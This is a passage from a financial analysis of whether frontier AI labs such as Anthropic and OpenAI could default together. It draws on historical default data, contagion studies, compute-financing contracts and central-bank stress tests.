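Modern samples mix many industries, and none covers a period when most corporate borrowing went into one new technology. In *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2011) collected American default rates from 1866 to 2008. In an average year, about 1.5% of corporate bonds by face value defaulted. Between 1873 and 1875, a total of 36% defaulted, far more than in any three years of the Great Depression.

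Railroads dominated the bond market of the 1870s, and many had borrowed heavily to lay track before there was enough traffic to pay for it. In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for one railroad, the Northern Pacific. Labs that commit to data centers before they have the revenue to pay for them are taking a similar risk, although so far a larger share of their funding has come from shareholders than was the case for the railroads.

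The 1870s also help in choosing the correlation ρ in the Vasicek model. The model treats the bond market as a large portfolio, here with an average three-year default rate of 4.5%, three times the yearly rate. If ρ is 0.20, the top of the range that Mori found in Moody's data, three years as bad as 1873–1875 should come about once in 900 three-year periods, compared with about once in 125 if ρ is 0.34. The record contains only 48 three-year periods, so the higher value fits the railroad crisis better. This check is rough because defaults by a few very large borrowers can sharply change totals measured by face value.

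Even in that crisis, nearly two-thirds of the bonds by value did not default. The five-lab example assumed that each lab has a 50% chance of failing in a bust, a higher rate than corporate bondholders faced in the worst three years on record. Anyone defending a figure that high for OpenAI or Anthropic would need to point to how little other business they have to fall back on.

In the study, share returns, share-price volatility and changes in economic output helped predict default rates, but the extra interest that investors demanded on corporate bonds did not. The fact that labs and neoclouds can borrow cheaply would therefore be weak evidence that they are safe from default.

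### When a rival fails

A bankruptcy can hurt a company's competitors by revealing that the whole industry is in trouble, or help them by removing a rival. *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) found that competitors' shares fell by about 1% on average. They fell more in heavily indebted industries and in those where the bankrupt company's shares had tended to move with its competitors'. In concentrated industries with little debt, however, competitors' shares rose.

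A bankruptcy's effect on competitors also depends on whether the failed company closes. Jorion and Zhang (2007), in *Good and Bad Credit Contagion*, studied credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default. The cost of insuring competitors' debts generally rose when a company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which it usually tries to reorganize and keep operating, and generally fell when a company filed for Chapter 7, in which it closes and sells what it owns. A reorganized company may return with smaller debts and undercut its competitors, while a closed one leaves customers for them to win.

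Frontier AI shares two features with industries in which competitors gain when a rival goes bankrupt. A handful of labs compete at the top, and they have funded themselves mostly by selling shares. But a lab that has promised to pay for computing power for years has a fixed bill much like a debt. AI valuations also tend to fall together, as Anthropic's did when technology shares dropped in November 2026, and Lang and Stulz found that this pattern went with larger losses for competitors.

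Whether one lab's failure helped or hurt the others would probably depend on its cause. If a lab closed after a fraud or a string of bad models, its customers would still want AI and would buy it from other labs. If it closed because businesses had stopped paying for AI, its rivals would gain few customers, and investors would have reason to worry about every other lab.

A rival's gains from a lab's failure may also come too late to replace lost funding. Suppose the failed lab had $30 billion a year in revenue and a rival picks up a third of it, keeping $5 billion a year after the cost of serving the new customers. If the failure also stops the rival from raising $20 billion that it needs this year, the extra income would take four years to cover the shortfall. A rival with plenty of cash doesn't have that shortfall and can benefit immediately.

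The failed lab's staff would go to whoever could pay them, and cheaper chips would help labs that rent computing power for short periods. A lab locked into a long contract at the old price would not benefit, and might be worse off because its competitors could offer the same service for less. So a rival's failure would help the strongest labs most, which makes it less likely that all of them fail but does much less to protect the weak ones.

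### When a customer fails

Lenders and suppliers have no such upside. *Credit Contagion from Counterparty Risk* (Jorion and Zhang, 2009) found that when a company went bankrupt, its creditors' share prices fell, their own debt cost more to insure, and they were more likely to get into financial trouble later. *Inter-firm Linkages and the Wealth Effects of Financial Distress along the Supply Chain* (Hertzel, Li and colleagues, 2008) found that suppliers' shares also fell, both when a customer filed for bankruptcy and when its distress first became apparent.

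*Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure* (Jacobson and von Schedvin, 2015) comes closest to showing failures spreading from one company to another. It uses Swedish records of trade credit, which suppliers extend when they deliver before being paid. Suppliers that lost money when a customer failed became significantly more likely to go bankrupt, and those that had extended more credit lost more.

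In all three studies, a company's default hurts the companies it owes money to. Labs are customers of cloud companies and chip makers, so a lab's failure would hit those suppliers first. It would bring down another lab only if a supplier passed on the damage, for instance by failing to finish a data center that both labs had counted on. *Financial Mathematics ’08 (2009)*, a report on a talk by Giesecke, gives the example of General Motors, whose failure could have hurt other car makers through the suppliers they shared. Labs that share a large and financially strong supplier are safer from this than labs that share an indebted neocloud.

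### From rated companies to AI labs

The samples used by Das and by Lando and their colleagues included only companies listed on a stock exchange, so OpenAI could not have been in them. Anthropic listed only in November 2026. Running the clock test on labs alone would also take a long time. Five labs, each with a default intensity of 5% a year, would together accumulate a quarter of an expected default a year. The 2007 study had 230 of its shortest stretches, and filling one of them at that rate would take eight years.

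The finding most likely to carry over to AI labs is that companies exposed to the same conditions tend to fail at the same times. It appears in every period and holds whoever is right about contagion. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 2007 study added only 1% to 4% of extra correlation because it already had a monthly measure of each company's health. Outsiders have no such measure for a private lab, so the relevant figure for them is closer to the 14% to 20% that researchers estimate before accounting for visible conditions. As with Mori's figures, the right number for labs could be even higher.

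The models could also overstate the near-term default risk of a fairly healthy lab. Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier, with shares worth $400 billion and enough cash for five years, also has debts of $50 billion and assets whose value typically moves by 60% a year. If its share price halves after a flat year, its distance to default drops from about 3.7 to 2.7. In Lando and Nielsen's fitted model, the lower distance and the 50% loss together multiply its default intensity by about ten. For an ordinary company, a crash like that often means it will soon struggle to pay its debts. This developer still has five years of cash, so the warning could come years too early.

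Default records also omit some of the failures that matter most here. A company funded mainly by shareholders can run short of cash, dismiss half its staff and sell itself for a fraction of its old value without missing a debt payment, so the databases would list it as a survivor.

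## What contracts and filings show about who depends on whom

If a lab failed, the companies it had promised to pay would lose money first, and its contracts identify them. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 and amended in November, describes more of these promises than any other public document. OpenAI has published no comparable document, though its partners' accounts contain some clues about its commitments.

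### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from non-cash revaluations of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to the prospectus figures in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The operating loss was only $693 million (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*). The other $7.7 billion or so also arose outside the company's operations and probably used little cash, since thezvi puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion.

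In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, it would have made an operating profit. The company had also run short of computing power and bought $5 billion of extra capacity at higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts.

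OpenAI's last full accounts cover 2025 and are public only because they leaked. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion that year and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. The gap between the two losses suggests large revaluations at OpenAI too, though the headline figures can't confirm it. In October 2026, OpenAI told investors that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of December, according to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers.

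The table sets these figures beside Anthropic's results for 2025, which come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and the leaked estimate of OpenAI's cash.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | over $8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Latest revenue, as a yearly rate | about $68 billion | $50 billion |
| Latest quarterly operating result | loss of $0.6 billion | not public |
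| Cash and similar funds, end of September 2026 | about $132 billion | over $100 billion |
| Long-term commitments | $900.9 billion | no reliable total |
| Due within 12 months | about $70 billion | not public |

Anthropic's bills rise steeply after the first year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. After the $70 billion due in the first year, Anthropic must pay roughly $380 billion by the end of 2030, or almost $120 billion a year for a little over three years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* similarly estimates that the five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver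 everything.

Even so, Anthropic could survive a long bust. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold 956 million shares at $83 each in its November listing, which comes to $79 billion before fees. It also planned private share sales of $26 billion. Together with its cash in September, that would give it about $237 billion. If its revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year and it spent $20 billion a year on everything except computing, it would use up $22 billion in the first year and about $69 billion in each later year, and would run out of money late in 2030. The $20 billion is a guess, somewhat above its rate of spending in early 2026. If revenue halved immediately, the money would last until the middle of 2029.

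Those dates assume that Anthropic gets no loans, gets out of none of its contracts, and has no creditors who can demand early payment. It is therefore hard to see how lost revenue alone could make both OpenAI and Anthropic fail in 2027, though a joint failure around 2029 or 2030 is much easier to imagine.

No such schedule exists for OpenAI. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The periods differ, so both figures could be right, but neither shows how much OpenAI would have to pay if its customers left.

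Many of these promises are take-or-pay contracts, which require payment whether or not the buyer uses the capacity. They weaken the hope that labs short of money in a bust would train fewer large models. According to Tom's Hardware, less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in early 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training and research. If customers left, Anthropic would have idle chips that it had to pay for anyway. Training another model on them would cost little extra, and a better model might win the customers back.

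### Suppliers that fund their customers

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, partly on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. The financing is circular because Nvidia's money goes to Anthropic, which pays Microsoft, which buys chips from Nvidia. If both companies invested the full amount, they would cover half the contract's price. A year later, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the planned buyers in Anthropic's private share sales, which totaled $26 billion, according to WGCU.

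In the earlier payment-loop example, all three companies defaulted because each had only $1 billion to spare. Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia have far more cash than that, so a bad year for Anthropic would not set off the same defaults. For now, the loop mainly makes demand for computing look more independent of its suppliers than it is.

Investing in AI developers also inflates the investors' reported profits. According to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, Amazon booked a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, and Anthropic also accounted for part of a $10.7 billion gain at Alphabet. A crash would reverse such gains, which would hurt the investors' reported earnings and perhaps their share prices but would not take cash from them.

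Some supplier funding would shrink or become more expensive in a bust. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it takes delivery of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. If AI shares collapsed, AMD's share price would miss the later targets, and OpenAI would not get those shares when it needed the money.

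Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. The loan could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of Google's specialized AI chips, called TPUs, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic would borrow by issuing notes that convert into its shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. In that case, the notes may also convert at 85% of the market price. Converting $10 billion of notes at that discount would take about 118 million new shares if the market price were $100, and about 294 million if it were $40.

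Anthropic's Broadcom loan might not be available at all in an emergency. Reuters reports that Anthropic warned some defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and limit its use of the loan to pay that debt. This could bring failure forward by years, because a company with enough cash for next year's payments may not have enough for several years' payments at once.

### The chips that Anthropic leases

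Much of Anthropic's future computing depends on special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that borrow for a single project. In the first large one, in June 2026, the plan was as follows, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, published shortly before the expected closing:

1. Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, find lenders for the vehicle.
2. The vehicle borrows about $6 billion through A1 notes, $25 billion through A2 notes and $4.5 billion through riskier B notes.
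3. It spends the money on TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, for data centers in four American states.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.
5. Broadcom promises to make up some of the lost value if the chips sell for too little, but only for the A notes.

If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle would have to sell the chips or find another tenant. The B noteholders would lose money first, since they rank behind the others and have no guarantee. If Anthropic failed early on and the chips sold for $20 billion, the B noteholders would lose everything and the A noteholders would be $11 billion short. Broadcom would cover some or all of that shortfall. The A noteholders would lose money only if the shortfall exceeded Broadcom's guarantee or Broadcom couldn't pay.

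A $63 billion vehicle announced in October has a more precise formula. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference, UA.News reports. With $60 billion outstanding, for example, that threshold is $43.5 billion. If the equipment sells for $48 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $12 billion. If it sells for $24 billion, Broadcom pays $19.5 billion and the lenders lose $16.5 billion, which is the most they can lose as long as Broadcom pays.

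TPU prices might well collapse if Anthropic defaulted, because it would be most likely to default when few other companies wanted more chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Google is the obvious buyer because it runs its own services on TPUs, but it could dictate the price.

Broadcom's guarantees on the two vehicles total at most about $74 billion. Broadcom also expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, so if Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would lose sales while paying out on its guarantees, and it might lose money on the loan too. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, thinks such guarantees can make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider system, according to UA.News.

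### Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave

In September 2025, the AI cloud provider CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers, subject to certain conditions.

If a large tenant stopped paying, CoreWeave would lose money first. Nvidia's promise covers unsold capacity, not unpaid bills, so CoreWeave would bear the missed payments and any cost of ending the contract. Nvidia would have to pay once the capacity counted as unsold. CoreWeave's lenders would be at risk only if Nvidia's payments and the remaining tenants' rent didn't cover the debt.

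If a tenant paying $5 billion a year left, for example, and CoreWeave rented half the space to new customers at 60% of the old price, they would bring in $1.5 billion a year. If Nvidia bought the other half at the old price, it would pay $2.5 billion a year, and the $6.3 billion it promised would last about two and a half years. CoreWeave would still receive $1 billion a year less than before. The promise would protect CoreWeave for a while if one tenant left, but probably not through a long slump in which several left and rents kept falling.

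Nvidia can afford $6.3 billion, and it benefits from keeping CoreWeave in business, because a bankrupt CoreWeave might sell its chips cheaply in competition with Nvidia's new ones. But in a slump, Nvidia's own sales would be falling, and other customers would be asking it for similar help.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Strong companies also borrow through separate vehicles. The main example in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) is Meta's Hyperion data center. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 toward a total cost of about $30 billion. Debt therefore covers about 90% of the project's cost, compared with 25% of Meta's own capital by book value at the end of 2025.

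Meta will be the only tenant. It has signed five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, but can give up some or all of the site at each renewal. The venture would then sell whatever Meta gave up, and Meta would pay any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. This residual value guarantee lets Meta leave early while assuring lenders that they will get their money back.

Who takes the first loss depends on why the rent stops. If Meta is healthy and leaves at a renewal date, Meta takes it, because it guaranteed a minimum sale price. For example, if the agreed minimum is $20 billion and a buyer pays $12 billion, Meta owes the other $8 billion. If Meta goes bankrupt, however, it may fail to pay the guarantee as well as the rent. The first loss then falls on the venture's owners, Blue Owl and Meta, who have only about $3 billion at stake. If the venture still owed all $27 billion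 of its debt, a sale at $18 billion would wipe out the owners' stake and leave the bondholders $9 billion short.

So the guarantee protects lenders if Meta changes its mind about AI, but not in the far less likely event that Meta collapses. It also reduces what Meta would save by closing its AI unit, because the company would still have to pay rent until the next renewal date or find another use for the site, and after that it might owe money under the guarantee. That gives its board a reason to keep the unit open in a bust.

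Meta pays for this flexibility through a higher interest rate. Beignet borrowed at 6.58%, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed directly at a rate at least one percentage point lower and saved more than $5 billion over the life of the bond. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, which helps it keep the high valuation that investors give to software companies.

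### Over $3 trillion in promises

In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Federal Reserve added up the commitments of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They had also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments through take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expected the debt on their balance sheets to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

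The $3 trillion and the $800 billion measure different things. Barr called the larger figure a "potential maximum nominal value". A guarantee costs nothing unless something goes wrong, and many of the lease payments are years away. For example, $100 billion paid evenly over 15 years is worth about $65 billion today at an interest rate of 6%. Much of the money will also buy computing power that the companies can use or sell.

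These promises could make the labs either less or more likely to fail together. Because rich companies have promised to pay, lenders rely less directly on the labs. If a lab failed, its cloud supplier could absorb the loss, keep paying the data center's owner and rent the space to someone else. But if the same few labs are the main users of the data centers these companies have promised to pay for, a bust would cut the companies' income and trigger their guarantees at the same time.

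Microsoft and Oracle depend on OpenAI to very different degrees. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs, capefearadvisors reports. That roughly $16 billion equals about 6% of Microsoft's 2025 revenue of $282 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue of $57 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would probably absorb the loss, while Oracle might pass much of its loss on to its own creditors.

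Lichtenberg reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. Expected losses are far smaller than that total because a loan to Microsoft or an electricity company is much safer than one to a half-built data center. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold most of the riskiest debt.

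*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. That was almost 8% of all their loans, up from less than 1%, but for the average fund the share was about 5%. An average fund that lost half of that money would lose about 2.5% of its loans, which would be painful but survivable. Most of these funds also lock in their investors' money for years, so a panic would not force them to demand early repayment. They could still refuse to make new loans, which is how labs would first be affected.

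Aldasoro and colleagues also found that AI companies paid almost the same interest margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. Lenders were treating AI companies as ordinary risks, while shareholders were pricing in extraordinary growth. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much. Their category includes data and cloud companies as well as AI developers, so these findings are weak evidence about the labs. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March 2026 and could not have financed large data centers alone, so they were in effect paying to use the hyperscalers' good credit. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, by late October.

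### The partners that OpenAI and Anthropic share

Microsoft has the closest ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It held 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit, and sells computing to both labs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* reports that Microsoft's contract with Anthropic is worth $44.9 billion and runs to May 2033. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would have spare computing capacity and one fewer lab to invest in, so it would have good reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, and perhaps to offer it cheaper terms.

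Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD also supply both labs or have agreed to do so. Broadcom seems the most likely to spread one lab's financial trouble to the other. If Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom had to pay tens of billions of dollars on its guarantees, Broadcom might refuse to offer OpenAI similar help. OpenAI would then have to pay for its chips sooner or order fewer of them. A healthy lab would survive that, though a weak one could be hurt.

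Oracle matters less to Anthropic. It isn't among the large suppliers that Mint lists from the prospectus, so a crisis at Oracle would affect Anthropic mainly by frightening lenders and shareholders. Anthropic does depend on two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and has agreed to rent up to $86 billion of Nvidia chips from them, thezvi notes. If OpenAI failed and lenders then abandoned the smaller cloud companies, Anthropic might not get all of that capacity, though it presumably wouldn't have to pay for what it didn't receive.

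The most direct link between two labs is Anthropic's rental of computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg's source identified it as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. If Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue, but the $75 billion it raised when it listed in June should allow it to survive for some time.

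The labs also share lenders. Blackstone took part in both of Anthropic's chip-financing vehicles, and Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley joined the second. Banks of that size lend throughout the industry. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough to support all the financing.

### Which links can break

Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX contracts, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once their fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that they could end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest. Cancelling would save about $37 billion a year. In the example where Anthropic's revenue halves, the savings would keep it operating roughly nine months longer, until spring 2030.

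SpaceX has the same right, so it could take the capacity back if someone else offered more. Anthropic's right to leave lowers its own financial risk but raises that of its rival xAI, because SpaceX, xAI's parent, would lose a dollar of revenue for every dollar Anthropic saved.

Most of the other large contracts offer no such exit. Anthropic can leave its Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals mainly if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, Infobae reports, citing Data Center Dynamics. But all three suppliers own shares in Anthropic and would lose part of their investment if they forced it into bankruptcy. They could instead delay payments or accept shares in place of cash. Google's contract is worth about $121 billion over roughly seven years, so a one-year deferral would cover about $17 billion, compared with Alphabet's 2025 revenue of more than $400 billion.

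The effect of a bust would also depend on when it came. The equipment in the October vehicle starts to arrive in 2027, and Hyperion's leases begin in 2029. If a bust came before a supplier had built a data center or bought its chips, both sides might prefer to cancel and settle for a fee. A signed lease would still bind the tenant, but a supplier that had spent little would have less reason to insist on full payment. If the bust came in 2029, most of the buildings would be finished and the lenders would be waiting for rent.

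### What outsiders still can't see

Figures for Anthropic's planned spending rose within a few weeks. In September 2026, Reuters reported at least $518 billion, about 80% of it fixed or due regardless of use. The first public prospectus left the total blank, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion from the individual contracts, according to IBTimes UK. Amendments to the prospectus then put the total at $895.4 billion and later $900.9 billion. Some of the increase came from new deals and some from different ways of counting. The last figure excludes another $150–175 billion of planned purchases without fixed amounts, according to Mint.

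Accounting rules delay when some other commitments appear on balance sheets. Under American rules, Meta records neither its future Hyperion rent nor its guarantee as a liability, although Van Nieuwerburgh points out that it is certain to owe one or the other. Barr warned that such opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors can't tell who bears the risk.

OpenAI is much harder to assess. It has filed confidentially for a listing, according to Tom's Hardware, so regulators may already know more than the public. Outsiders don't know how much it must pay each year, which contracts it can cancel, or whether one missed payment would make other debts due. Those terms matter as much as its reported $100 billion in liquid funds. OpenAI might survive a long slump by shrinking if its contracts allow it to, but if they don't and they also include early-payment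 clauses, it could default before it had spent half its cash.

The accounts of OpenAI's suppliers give only partial information. Oracle and Microsoft publish totals that combine many customers, and SpaceX reported its dependence on one tenant without naming the tenant. If OpenAI began to delay payments, the public might first learn of it from a supplier's quarterly results, up to three months later.

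## What stress tests predict and what the autumn 2026 sell-off showed

Contracts show who would lose money if a lab stopped paying, but not how much money a crash would destroy or how soon lower prices would lead to missed payments. Economists have tried to estimate the size of the loss with stress tests, which assume a shock and work out who bears the losses. The sharp fall in AI shares and bonds in the autumn of 2026 gives some evidence about the timing.

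### What lenders would lose in a crash

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, describes his stress test in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. He assumes that AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion in value and calculates that lenders would lose about $60–140 billion, or roughly $1 for every $100 that shareholders lose. He starts from an estimate of who has lent what:

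| Type of lending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520 billion |
| Project and data center loans | $250 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
| Loans to specialist computing firms, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |

These total a little over $1 trillion, so Hepp's range implies a loss of 6–13%. As a hypothetical example, if lenders lost nothing on the hyperscalers' bonds, 10% on project loans and asset-backed securities, 25% on private credit, and 40% on loans secured by chips, they would lose $95 billion in total, which is within Hepp's range.

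Lenders lose so much less than shareholders because a data center with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its debts even when share prices crash. Lenders run into trouble when the tenant's finances weaken, when a loan falls due and nobody will refinance it, or when the collateral's value drops below the minimum set in the loan agreement.

Hepp calls the $10–14 trillion an illustration, not a forecast. The $200 billion for private credit is his own estimate, and he leaves out about $675 billion of leases that the hyperscalers have signed but not yet started. He also compares Broadcom, which has promised to cover losses on Anthropic's chips, to the bond insurers of the 2008 crisis, which were weakest when they had to pay out.

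Most of the first losses would fall on private credit funds and specialist AI lending vehicles, and through them on pension plans, endowments and some insurers. Banks would lose less because other lenders usually take losses before them. Hepp therefore doesn't expect a repeat of 2008. He thinks the damage could appear gradually, as failed refinancings, weaker fundraising and delayed projects.

In May 2026, the European Central Bank simulated a severe global shock to private credit and similarly found that eurozone banks, insurers and funds would suffer only "limited" direct losses, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds could lose more if the shock spread to shares, risky bonds and loans to indebted companies.

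Both exercises measure losses to lenders, which are a poor guide to whether labs survive. Lenders could lose $100 billion in total whether or not the labs survived. Ten neoclouds could default and cost their lenders $50 billion while OpenAI and Anthropic kept operating. OpenAI could also run out of cash and shrink to a fraction of its size with little loss to lenders, because it has raised most of its money from shareholders.

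Hepp's expectation of a slow crisis may matter more for safety than his total. In a slow crisis, a lab could be short of money for a year or more without defaulting, and its managers would be making decisions about testing and releases throughout that time.

### Central banks' warnings in November

In the Federal Reserve's November survey of market contacts, 20 of the 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, Mint (2026) reports. About half also named a fall in the price of risky assets, up from about a third. The survey covered what worried respondents, not how likely they thought a crash was.

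The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November, warned that AI companies' valuations depend on very ambitious earnings. It estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets by mid-2026, according to Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026). The Fed's total was about $3 trillion. Anthropic may account for part of the gap, since Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* names it among the eight companies in the ECB's total, and Lichtenberg does not list it among the seven in the Fed's.

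Most hyperscalers spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in, according to ECB findings reported in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The ECB also found that investors were demanding more interest from them than from other companies with the same credit rating, and suggests that investors may consider the ratings too generous. Alphabet and Meta, which own frontier labs, are still a long way from distress. But a parent that has to borrow for its data centers must explain its AI spending to lenders, which it didn't have to do when it paid from its own profits.

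### Whether labs could keep borrowing

In August 2026, the research group Epoch AI used Anthropic as a test case to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The total included the $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centers. Google has promised to cover part of the losses on the data centers if the tenant, a cloud company called Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

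The interest rates on the chip loans show how much lenders relied on Anthropic's partners. The largest group lent $24 billion at 5.75%, with early repayment and Broadcom's backing. A smaller group lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% with neither protection. Broadcom's backing therefore lowered the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, since early repayment may explain part of the gap.

Epoch's argument depends on the partners' own credit staying strong, but that credit had weakened by early November. The cost of insuring Broadcom's debt against default rose 49% in a month, and Amazon's rose 44%, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

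Higher interest alone would do little harm to a deal of this size. If lenders had ignored Broadcom's promise and charged the full 2.75 points on the $24 billion, Anthropic would have paid about $660 million more a year, or 1% of its revenue. The deal is also hard to undo because its lenders have already committed the money, although they release it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

The difficulty comes with the next deals. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI by 2028, and the first $34.5 billion paid for a little over one gigawatt. At the same price, 20 gigawatts would cost almost $700 billion, and an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest would add $19 billion a year. The first deal exposed Broadcom to losses of as much as $29 billion. If it backed the same share of the whole program, its exposure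 could approach $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already paid. Lenders would have good reason to doubt that Broadcom could pay that much just after its biggest customers had defaulted.

Epoch's reasoning holds up for the next year or so, and the $63 billion financing vehicle announced in October supports it, but it is much weaker for 2028 and beyond. The easy borrowing that lets the labs keep growing now also leaves them with larger fixed payments later, so a late bust would hurt them more.

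Other forecasts disagree about how long the money will last:

- Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $440 billion of debt in 2027, up from $296 billion so far in 2026.
- Bank of America expects all AI-related borrowing to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then fall 23% in 2028, to $531 billion.
- Gartner, a research firm, expects data center operators to need $8.5 trillion through 2030 while AI brings in only $3.6 trillion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*.

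Bank of America's figure for 2028 would still be slightly above the 2026 level. But labs have signed contracts on the assumption of growth, and Anthropic's bills will average almost $120 billion a year by then. Gartner also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will "cease independent operations". That would include neoclouds bought by larger companies, so it is not a forecast that 80% will default.

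The most alarming claim about the hyperscalers is that they "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately" with their investment (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). The five largest spent $381 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026, and may spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter use the bankruptcy risk as a starting point to infer how much productivity growth the companies must expect. Their model assumes that financing adjusts without friction, so it can't show what happens when financing stops. A hyperscaler whose profits disappoint can also cut the following year's spending long before it goes bankrupt.

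The estimate for 2027 is circular, as are most forecasts of AI spending. The figure for Amazon, for example, depends on OpenAI and Anthropic buying the computing they have promised to buy. They can do so only if customers or investors give them the money.

### From CoreWeave's slump to Anthropic's listing

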